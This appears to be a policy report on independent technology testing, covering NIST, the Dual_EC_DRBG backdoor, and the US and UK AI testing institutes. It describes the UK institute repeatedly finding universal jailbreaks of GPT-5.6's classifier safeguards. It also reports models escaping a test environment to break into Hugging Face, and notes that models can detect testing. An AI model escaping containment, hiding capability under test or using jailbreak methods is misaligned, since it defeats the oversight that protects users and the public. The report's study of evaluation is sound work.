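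Martin concludes that Astin's victory was "political and institutional" and did not rest on persuading the government of the facts. That seems right, and it supports the political explanation. OTA had influential friends too, but none of them could threaten to quit the missile programme. Even so, the Bureau eventually gave up testing commercial products, after a second committee recommended that the Commerce Secretary share responsibility for policy on the tests to shield the scientists from politics.

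### How NIST tests face recognition

NIST's tests of face recognition software avoid most of the trouble that AD-X2 caused, because the companies ask for them and know the rules beforehand. A developer compiles its algorithm into a software library that fits an interface NIST specifies (NIST, 2020). NIST can run the library without seeing how it works, so the developer can keep the algorithm's workings secret.

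NIST also keeps its test photographs secret, so that developers cannot prepare their software for them. Software that has already processed a set of pictures may have memorised them, and would then score well even if it were bad at recognising new faces. NIST was testing on unseen photographs by 2006. For the 2018 test it held 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, including twins and people photographed years apart, according to Machine Design. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* explains that many of NIST's images come from police bookings, visa applications and border crossings. The government collects these images in its ordinary work, and few companies could assemble a similar set.

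Some of the tests cover verification, in which the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. Others cover identification, in which it searches a database for one face. An identification algorithm can miss a person who is in the database, or return somebody else when the right person isn't there. A stricter threshold for a match makes the second error less common but the first more common. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) therefore gives the rate of each error along with the size of the database and the threshold. It also distinguishes identification, where the software applies a threshold, from investigation, where it applies none and returns its best candidates for someone to examine.

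NIST then publishes the error rates beside each developer's name and updates them as new software arrives. By February 2023 it had evaluated more than 300 identification algorithms from over 100 developers. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that the French company IDEMIA led one category, with 99.88 percent correct matches in a mugshot test involving 12 million faces. In verification, a more crowded field, an Entrust algorithm ranked 178th at matching visa photographs with border photographs in the update of January 23, 2026. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* presented this as an improvement, because the algorithm's predecessor had ranked 289th.

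No law requires these companies to take part. They do so because buyers look at the rankings, and a company that stays out leaves the list to its competitors. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its "top performance" in the latest identification test reaffirmed its leadership. ROC (2025), an American developer, used its results to promote its software for border checks and large investigative searches. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that a substantial majority of the industry takes part. In Astin's day the Bureau forbade manufacturers to use its name in advertising. NIST still states that its results are not endorsements, but companies now take part mainly so that they can advertise them.

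A company that wants the ranking also has to accept measurements it might not have chosen to make. In 2019 NIST reported how face recognition error rates differed between demographic groups, using 18.3 million images and 189 algorithms from 99 developers. A trade association running the same tests might eventually have studied this too, but it would have had less reason to do so quickly.

The method has limits. Developers submit prototypes, so a score may not reflect the product a police force buys, and a good algorithm can still do badly with a poor camera or a careless operator. A company that submits often may also learn a little about the hidden photographs from its scores, although each score reveals very little. These limits are not serious when the aim is to compare algorithms on the same task, but they matter more if a buyer takes a high rank as proof that a whole system is safe to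 use.

### A standard that NIST could not judge

The face tests work partly because NIST can score an algorithm without understanding it, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Cryptography is harder to test because a flawed method can produce results that look perfect.

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker cannot guess, and computers usually make them by feeding a random starting value into a fixed procedure called a deterministic random bit generator. In the 2000s NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wrote a standard containing four such generators. The NSA supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which relies on two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point, and on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to recover the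 number from the two points.

The generator holds a secret number, *s*. It multiplies *Q* by *s* and releases most of the digits of the result, then multiplies *P* by *s* to get its next secret number. This is safe if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. But if whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, that person can take one output, try the possibilities for the few missing digits, and recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *sP*, which yields the generator's next secret number. That person can then predict every later output, though the output still looks almost random to everyone else.

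Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, acknowledged in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that people had pointed out both the possible backdoor and a slight bias in the generator's output while the standard was still in draft. NIST's standards included a way to choose the generator's points so that anyone could check that they hid no backdoor, but apparently nobody used it. He wrote that NIST had relied on the NSA for knowledge of elliptic curves that its own staff lacked, and that the small group of editors had ignored or played down warnings from outside. One of those editors championed the generator, and the group wanted products that already used it to comply with the standard. Because NIST listed the NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements, readers could not easily tell how much of the text was theirs.

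In September 2013 news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the agency had planted a backdoor in the generator. NIST told everyone to stop using it and by early 2015 was removing it from the standard. In February 2014 NIST had asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate with help from seven experts, including Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption method. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), urged NIST to hire more cryptographers. It said NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but had to be able to judge that advice for itself and refuse it when necessary.

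That is a good definition of independence, and it applies as much to advice from another agency as to a manufacturer's data. No company had pressured NIST. A 2002 law required it to consult agencies such as the NSA, which had far more cryptographers. NIST had lost the third part of evaluation capacity, the ability to check what it was told, to another government agency with a different mission. The committee also asked NIST's managers to review the requirement to work with the NSA and to seek changes wherever it hindered NIST's work.

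This case is a serious objection to the measurement view. NIST owned the standard and controlled its text, but it lacked people with enough authority to get one part removed by objecting to it. Outsiders saw the problem, so open review might have been enough if the editors had listened. The committee encouraged NIST to choose future methods through public competitions. Kelsey thought better procedures would mostly fall short unless NIST had more independent expertise. Money was also a problem. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) quotes the committee's chairman on the range of work the institute had to do: "This is not mission very difficult, this is mission impossible."

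### The 2026 platform and the limits of the method

In July 2026 NIST extended the held-out data method to general AI models. Its new platform, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), accepts contributions of two kinds. Organisations with unpublished data supply a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models in a closed environment and publishes their scores by name with a measure of uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far, all of which ask a model to interpret images:

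| Task | Trials | What NIST scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Judging images of variants in human DNA | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in imagery | 3,000 | A cost function for detection errors |

At launch, the platform had results from a single model, and NIST (2026) planned in its road map to add tests in four phases, eventually reaching hundreds. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* that a score on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. The three tasks measure useful skills and do not look for danger, so they would not have given warning of an incident reported before the launch. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* noted reports of OpenAI models escaping a test environment and breaking into Hugging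 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

NIST's earlier successes depended on conditions that are harder to meet with AI models, most obviously low testing costs. From March 1952 to May 1953, eleven staff at the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, tested the battery additive AD-X2 on 126 batteries while also doing other work. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes specialists in each danger and much more computing than testing face recognition does.

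Repeating a test is also harder with a chatbot. A face-matching library should give the same score each time NIST runs it on the same photographs. A chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time, and small changes in wording can alter the answer, so the tester has to run many trials and decide which versions of a question count. Blinding the test is harder too, because a capable model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, whereas Astin could hide from his staff which batteries held the powder.

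NIST also needs to keep its test material secret from the companies it tests. Face recognition companies give NIST their software, so its photographs never have to leave its control. The developer of a leading AI model may not want to hand over something so valuable, and if it offers access only through its own servers, it receives every question NIST asks. A contract could forbid the developer to store the questions or train on them, but NIST would have to trust the developer to comply.

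The most important condition is probably that the trade agrees on what a good result is. Face recognition companies accept NIST's error rates because everybody wants the software to match the right faces. Astin's tests were not accepted in this way outside the laboratory, and he never convinced Ritchie's senators that controlled experiments were better evidence than loyal customers. AI is closer to his situation. NIST itself is moving away from universal tests for some purposes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST published a draft framework, TEVV-Athlon, to help organisations build their own assessments instead. That may well suit a hospital or a bank choosing software, but it is less useful to a government comparing the risks of rival models, which needs the same test for all of them.

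A tester who examined only the output of Dual_EC_DRBG would have found a slight bias but no sign of the hidden relationship between the points. A model could likewise do well on every question NIST asks and still behave badly in a situation that no question covers. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates frontier models, therefore needs staff who can work out where such behaviour might occur, and data that the companies have never seen.

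## The US center for testing AI models, 2023 to 2026

CAISI is part of NIST and has inherited some of its strengths. Its staff build their own tests, keep some of them secret, and can check a company's figures against their own. But Congress has never passed a law creating the center, developers don't have to submit models to it, and in fiscal 2026 it had about $15 million to spend. If owning the measurements were enough to keep a testing body independent, CAISI should have stayed independent despite these weaknesses.

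### An office built on agreements

The Commerce Department created the center as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An administration can set up an office this way without waiting for Congress, and the next one can just as easily rename it, give it other work or close it.

The new office could not require developers to provide their models, so it negotiated for access. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements in 2024, and the center began evaluating models before their public release. NIST lists one evaluation that the center conducted jointly with AISI, its British counterpart. Developers of leading AI models, unlike face recognition companies, do not need a government ranking to win customers. Working with CAISI mostly gets them a second opinion on dangers and some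 goodwill in Washington.

The change of president in January 2025 unsettled the office. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and that month news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss several hundred probationary employees. Recent hires count as probationary, and the office, little more than a year old, had many. It is unclear how many people CAISI itself lost.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the center's name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". NIST (2025) announced that the center would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. Testing continued despite the change of tone. Under its current mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center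 must concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for backdoors in foreign systems. It must also guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments, an awkward duty for a body that tests American companies' products.

In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the center had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs to fit the new administration's priorities. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and related research. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to Fortune (2026). The announcement of the agreements soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy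 is taking shape* (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter, who said CAISI had been ordered to take it down while the White House worked out a new policy. The agreements still appear to be in place.

### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, shows what its staff can do. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI didn't need permission to test it. CAISI's engineers ran the model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check their setup, they reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

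CAISI (2026) then compared V4 with three American models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields. It had committed itself to its overall suite of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop a test after seeing who did well on it. These are seven of the nine, with the percentage of tasks each model solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
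| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
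| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |

All four models scored above 90 percent on the other two benchmarks, which test mathematics. V4's score on the hacking challenges is an estimate based on a subset of them.

CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, and only a limited number of outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks CAISI used. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges. In its technical report, DeepSeek used benchmarks it had selected and rated V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. CAISI rated V4 level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

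CAISI combines the results of many tests into one figure using item response theory, a method from examinations that treats each model as a student and each task as a question. A model has a capability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability *p* = σ(θ − δ). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it gives one half when capability and difficulty are equal. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with equal weight for each field. It reports capability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

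V4 scored 800 on this scale, give or take 28. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's. If GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving a task, V4 would be expected to solve it about one time in fifteen.

The eight-month lag is less certain than the scores behind it, because it depends on trend lines fitted to the leading models and on CAISI's choice to count five fields equally. A buyer who only needed mathematics would find hardly any gap. The results also don't prove that V4 had memorised public questions, since it may just be worse at long practical tasks like PortBench and the hacking challenges. Still, a government that relied on DeepSeek's report would have judged the Chinese company about six months closer to the American frontier than CAISI did.

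CAISI needs more help to test American models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, describes how staff reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. To measure the American models' full abilities, staff tested them with some safeguards switched off, which the public versions don't allow. CAISI presumably got that access through its agreements, so here it depends on industry. It also has to send its private test questions outside its own servers, a problem NIST has with AI models generally.

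### Two directors gone in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. The White House had him removed four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but sources told Mitchell that Burns was still being onboarded when the department settled on someone else. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

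Chris Fall, who had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. On June 2 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which assigned the classified testing of models' hacking abilities to other agencies and did not mention CAISI. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the *Journal*, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

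Fall resigned on July 20, according to Quartz (2026). A Commerce Department spokesperson said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also act as head of CAISI, but did not explain Fall's departure (quoted in Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

CAISI was renamed a second time in the autumn, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST had relabelled its main AI page by September 30. The center's published duties seem to have changed little apart from the new term.

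On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the center, which would be around the time Burns lost the job.

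### What CAISI stopped publishing

News reports of the June instruction seem to conflict with NIST's website. In November ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. But NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. Two guidance documents are newer still, one on handling incidents during training and testing, and one on measuring how much a model improves what people can do.

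The two accounts fit together if the pause applied mainly to American models. Every assessment that NIST lists since June is about a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. The center already followed this pattern before June. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November, but the last report NIST lists on an American model's pre-deployment test dates from the Biden administration. Most of the 40 or more evaluations the center had completed by May therefore went unpublished anyway. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it has continued testing frontier models as before.

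The instruction therefore probably removed fewer reports than the headlines suggested. But it also meant that the public could not count on hearing from the government's own testers about American models just as those models were alarming Washington. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked Cairncross and Kratsios to allow publication "to the extent possible" and praised CAISI's public comparisons with Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report appeared three weeks later. The letter may have helped, though the *Journal* had described the instruction as a pause from the start.

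The reports that did appear were useful. The Kimi K3 assessment came out a week after the model's release and before its developer was due to publish the weights. In one test, K3 attacked a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers could run only some of their usual tests, so K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Scores on that benchmark can also vary between reports. GLM-5.2 got about 21 percent in its own report and 24 percent in the K3 one.

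The GLM-5.2 report covered safeguards as well as ability. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit and left out the malicious wording. CAISI cautioned that anyone who runs an open-weight model can get around its safeguards.

### Who decided about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little to do with either decision.

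Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. In the second week of June it released Fable, a public version with more safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday, June 11, to say that users could bypass the safeguards on both models. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities through Fable. On Friday night the Commerce Department imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline.

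Administration officials said that Anthropic had known about the risk and released Fable anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. If so, the government blocked the model within days of approving it.

CAISI appears to have tested the model shortly before the block, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. But Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none of them worked at CAISI. Lutnick signed the letter, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the Monday after the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes Lutnick negotiating over access to AI models at the G7 summit while Fall handled technical meetings in Washington.

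OpenAI's case was more orderly. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American company to hold back a model before release. OpenAI agreed and launched the model for a few "trusted partners". About two weeks later, the White House cleared a general release after technical testing and talks with the company's executives (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

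CAISI may have done some of that testing. Transformer calls CAISI's role in the GPT-5.6 decision peripheral. It notes that in their published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. That suggests CAISI played a small part, but it could have reported weaknesses privately. Johnson, by contrast, wrote in July that the White House had made the center's work a key means of deciding which models mark a real jump in ability. CAISI's private influence is hard to trace, as OTA's was. It is clearer that nobody had to ask CAISI anything or act on its answer, whereas a drug company must do both with the FDA.

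### Security and coordination

Explaining the move of CAISI's leaders, a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring them closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Events in June support this argument, because several offices were competing for control and the technical staff had little influence. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

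The pause in publication came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is a real case for secrecy, since a report on which unreleased model writes the best attack code would show thieves what to steal. CAISI also leads only unclassified evaluations, while agencies such as the NSA can use classified information in theirs. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain everything the government did. The GLM-5.2 report published hacking scores for the preview version of Mythos, tested with some safeguards switched off, a month after the government had blocked the model. It's also hard to see the danger in a web page announcing that three companies had signed agreements.

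Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer now at the security company HackerOne, told Axios that CAISI's absence from the June order was "hard to ignore" and would make people ask whether its role was shrinking. Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could change or mute findings to suit the industry. Other people told ABC News that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. No public evidence shows that officials have altered a test result.

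### Ten million dollars or fifteen

News reports disagree about CAISI's budget because some leave out a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The center also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computing projects. IFP, a think tank that wants a larger center, adds half of the loan to the appropriation to get $15 million. The same difference explains why one account puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's and another puts it at almost six times. The loan covered spending only through September 2026, so the $10 million that ABC News reported in November is probably the better current figure.

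IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for roughly 43 employees, with nothing left for computing. It estimates that a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year, and one able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Mythos appeared.

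A bill in the House would give CAISI a legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25. It would authorise $20 million a year, the most that a House spending rule allowed, according to Transformer. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said that was not enough and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

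The House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the center's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the option of publishing evaluations. That might make it harder for officials to repeat the June instruction. But the agreements with developers would stay voluntary, and the director would get no power to regulate. Information from a developer could not become public without the developer's consent, and no government could use it to regulate that developer's related activities. The bill would also let the center hire no more than 15 experts on special high pay, and it would expire after five years.

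Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and the bill would not require anyone to wait for the center's work. CAISI's legal status would be closer to OTA's than to the Congressional Budget Office's.

### The four questions applied to CAISI

CAISI has considerable freedom to choose what to test. It writes some of its own benchmarks and commits to a suite of tests before seeing the results. But its budget limits how many dangers it can study, and if the October reports are right, White House officials now supervise its leaders.

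The center can get the evidence it needs about any open-weight model, so it has the freest access to Chinese models, which are behind American ones by its own figures. It needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model, and Obernolte's bill would not change that.

CAISI's staff can check a developer's result and refute it. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The center has not published a similar correction of an American company's claim, though it has people who could produce one, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

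The center's power to report or act is its weakest point. It cannot block a release, and since June it has published only what the White House allows. The Commerce Department silenced the Bureau in much the same way over AD-X2, but CAISI has far too few staff to protect itself with a threatened walkout. So far, its political superiors have restricted it more than the industry has. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in early June, about a week before the *Journal* reported the order to stop publishing, though the company gave up little by doing so.

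## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same models as CAISI and has no more legal power over them. No act of Parliament created it, and a developer can refuse to give it a model. But it has several times CAISI's budget, and in 2026 it kept publishing findings about American models during months when CAISI did not. Legal power doesn't account for that difference, so the comparison is mainly evidence about the effects of skill, money and political protection.

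### A start-up inside a ministry

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023, building on the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was only months old. Ministers argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that companies did most of the testing of their own leading models and nobody outside could verify the results. They also argued that only a government could run some of the tests, because those tests required very sensitive national security knowledge.

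The same paper gave the institute little power to act on a bad test result. The institute would not be a regulator or declare any system "safe", and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Companies would share information voluntarily. These limits probably made it easier for developers to agree to testing, much as European executives talked freely to the Office of Technology Assessment because it could not keep their products off the market.

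AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but describes its design as "like a startup in the government". In practice, this mostly means it can hire people a ministry normally couldn't. Its 2025 job adverts offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, with a special allowance making up about half the pay at the top of the range. The leading developers pay far more, so the institute also recruits by offering interesting work and early access to new models. It has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

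The institute has given its budget as £66 million a financial year. If 100 technical staff all earned the top salary, their pay would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the budget. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, so the annual increase could be modest or very large.

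AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers on which the government is spending more than £1.5 billion. They are useful for research and for running open-weight models, but they don't help much with a model like GPT-5.6, because its developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on machines it controls.

The institute is well connected in government. Adam Beaumont, its interim director until Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell took over, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

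AISI had difficulty getting access to models at first. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies backed government testing of models before release, but the following April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and AISI now routinely gets access to models before release.

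### How AISI tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the White House's request. It rated the model "High" for ability in hacking and in biology and chemistry, one level below its most serious rating, and added filters. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on either subject. If it does, another model checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's policy and blocks it if so. AISI tried to get past these filters.

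OpenAI gave the testers help that no real attacker would have. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document published on July 9, AISI could see the blocking model's written reasoning, the exact wording of the policy, and live feedback on how the classifiers labelled each message. Four private testing firms had access to the same safeguards from June 3, about five weeks before the card came out. AISI worked in several rounds, presumably over roughly the same weeks.

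The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. These matter most for hacking, because an attack can take hundreds of exchanges and finding a new trick for each one would be slow. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it, with no apparent loss of ability.

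After each round of testing, AISI reported its findings, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI tried again. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported. AISI still expected further testing to turn up similar ones, and OpenAI published that expectation in its own document.

OpenAI's internal results alone would have made the safeguards look stronger. The company had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips in an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found solved 83 percent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark when nothing blocked it, 10 percent against an early version of the safeguards, and none after further fixes. Both sets of results can be correct, because blocking one attack is weak evidence that the safeguards will block the next. Readers therefore need AISI's result to interpret OpenAI's final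 score of zero.

The public got a paragraph in OpenAI's document, without the jailbreaks themselves, which would have been dangerous to print. OpenAI released the model.

### What a token limit hides

AISI also measures what models can do when no filter stops them. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model capable of hacking. AISI had early access to the model, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges, while no model could solve any of them before April 2025.

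The other is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to take over from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" is the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 later attempted. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Mythos failed a range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack the equipment. The ranges had no security staff watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI would not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

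AISI stopped each attempt at The Last Ones after 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Mythos was still making progress at that point. Such limits keep tests affordable, and they did little harm when models got stuck early and would have wasted any extra tokens. But in March 2026 AISI reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

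The institute explained the problem that July in a briefing, *More compute, more capability*. An agent with more tokens can work longer on one attempt, noticing its mistakes and trying other routes, or it can start again several times. The number of tokens a task needs rises with the time it would take a skilled person. A minute's work takes thousands, an hour's takes millions and a week's takes billions. A fixed token limit is therefore enough for short tasks but cuts off long ones, which most resemble a real attack, so a model may fail them only because it ran out of tokens.

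The token budget has a large effect on the results. About 8 percent of AISI's narrow hacking tasks were solved only by models with at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes 80 percent of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

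Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a small token budget also makes progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported this on July 3 as a warning to developers and policymakers.

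AISI has established the link between human time and tokens only for hacking and software engineering, where an agent can check its own work by running the code. On a set of medical questions, extra tokens soon stopped helping. The briefing is therefore a strong argument against small token budgets in hacking tests, but a weaker one against small budgets in tests generally.

### What adequate testing costs

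Citing AISI's paper, Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that one run of Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, using the full 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and took around ten hours. Mythos cost five times as much per token. These prices allow a rough estimate of how a larger token limit affects a budget. The table assumes five attempts at each of the 78 hacking tasks in AISI's analysis, with every attempt using its full token allowance.

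| Token limit per attempt | Cost at Opus 4.6's price | Cost at Mythos's price |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | about $800 | about $4,000 |
| 50 million | about $16,000 | about $78,000 |
| 1 billion | about $310,000 | about $1.6 million |

These figures are upper limits, since an agent stops when it succeeds and token prices tend to fall. AISI can afford even the tests in the last row for a few models a year. For CAISI, one such test at the higher price would take roughly a sixth of its annual budget of about $10 million. A developer could supply the tokens free, but that would make the tester more dependent on the developer's goodwill.

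The cost of building the tests may be harder to control. AISI designed its hardest range, Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the country on computer security. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building it and expected it to last for some time.

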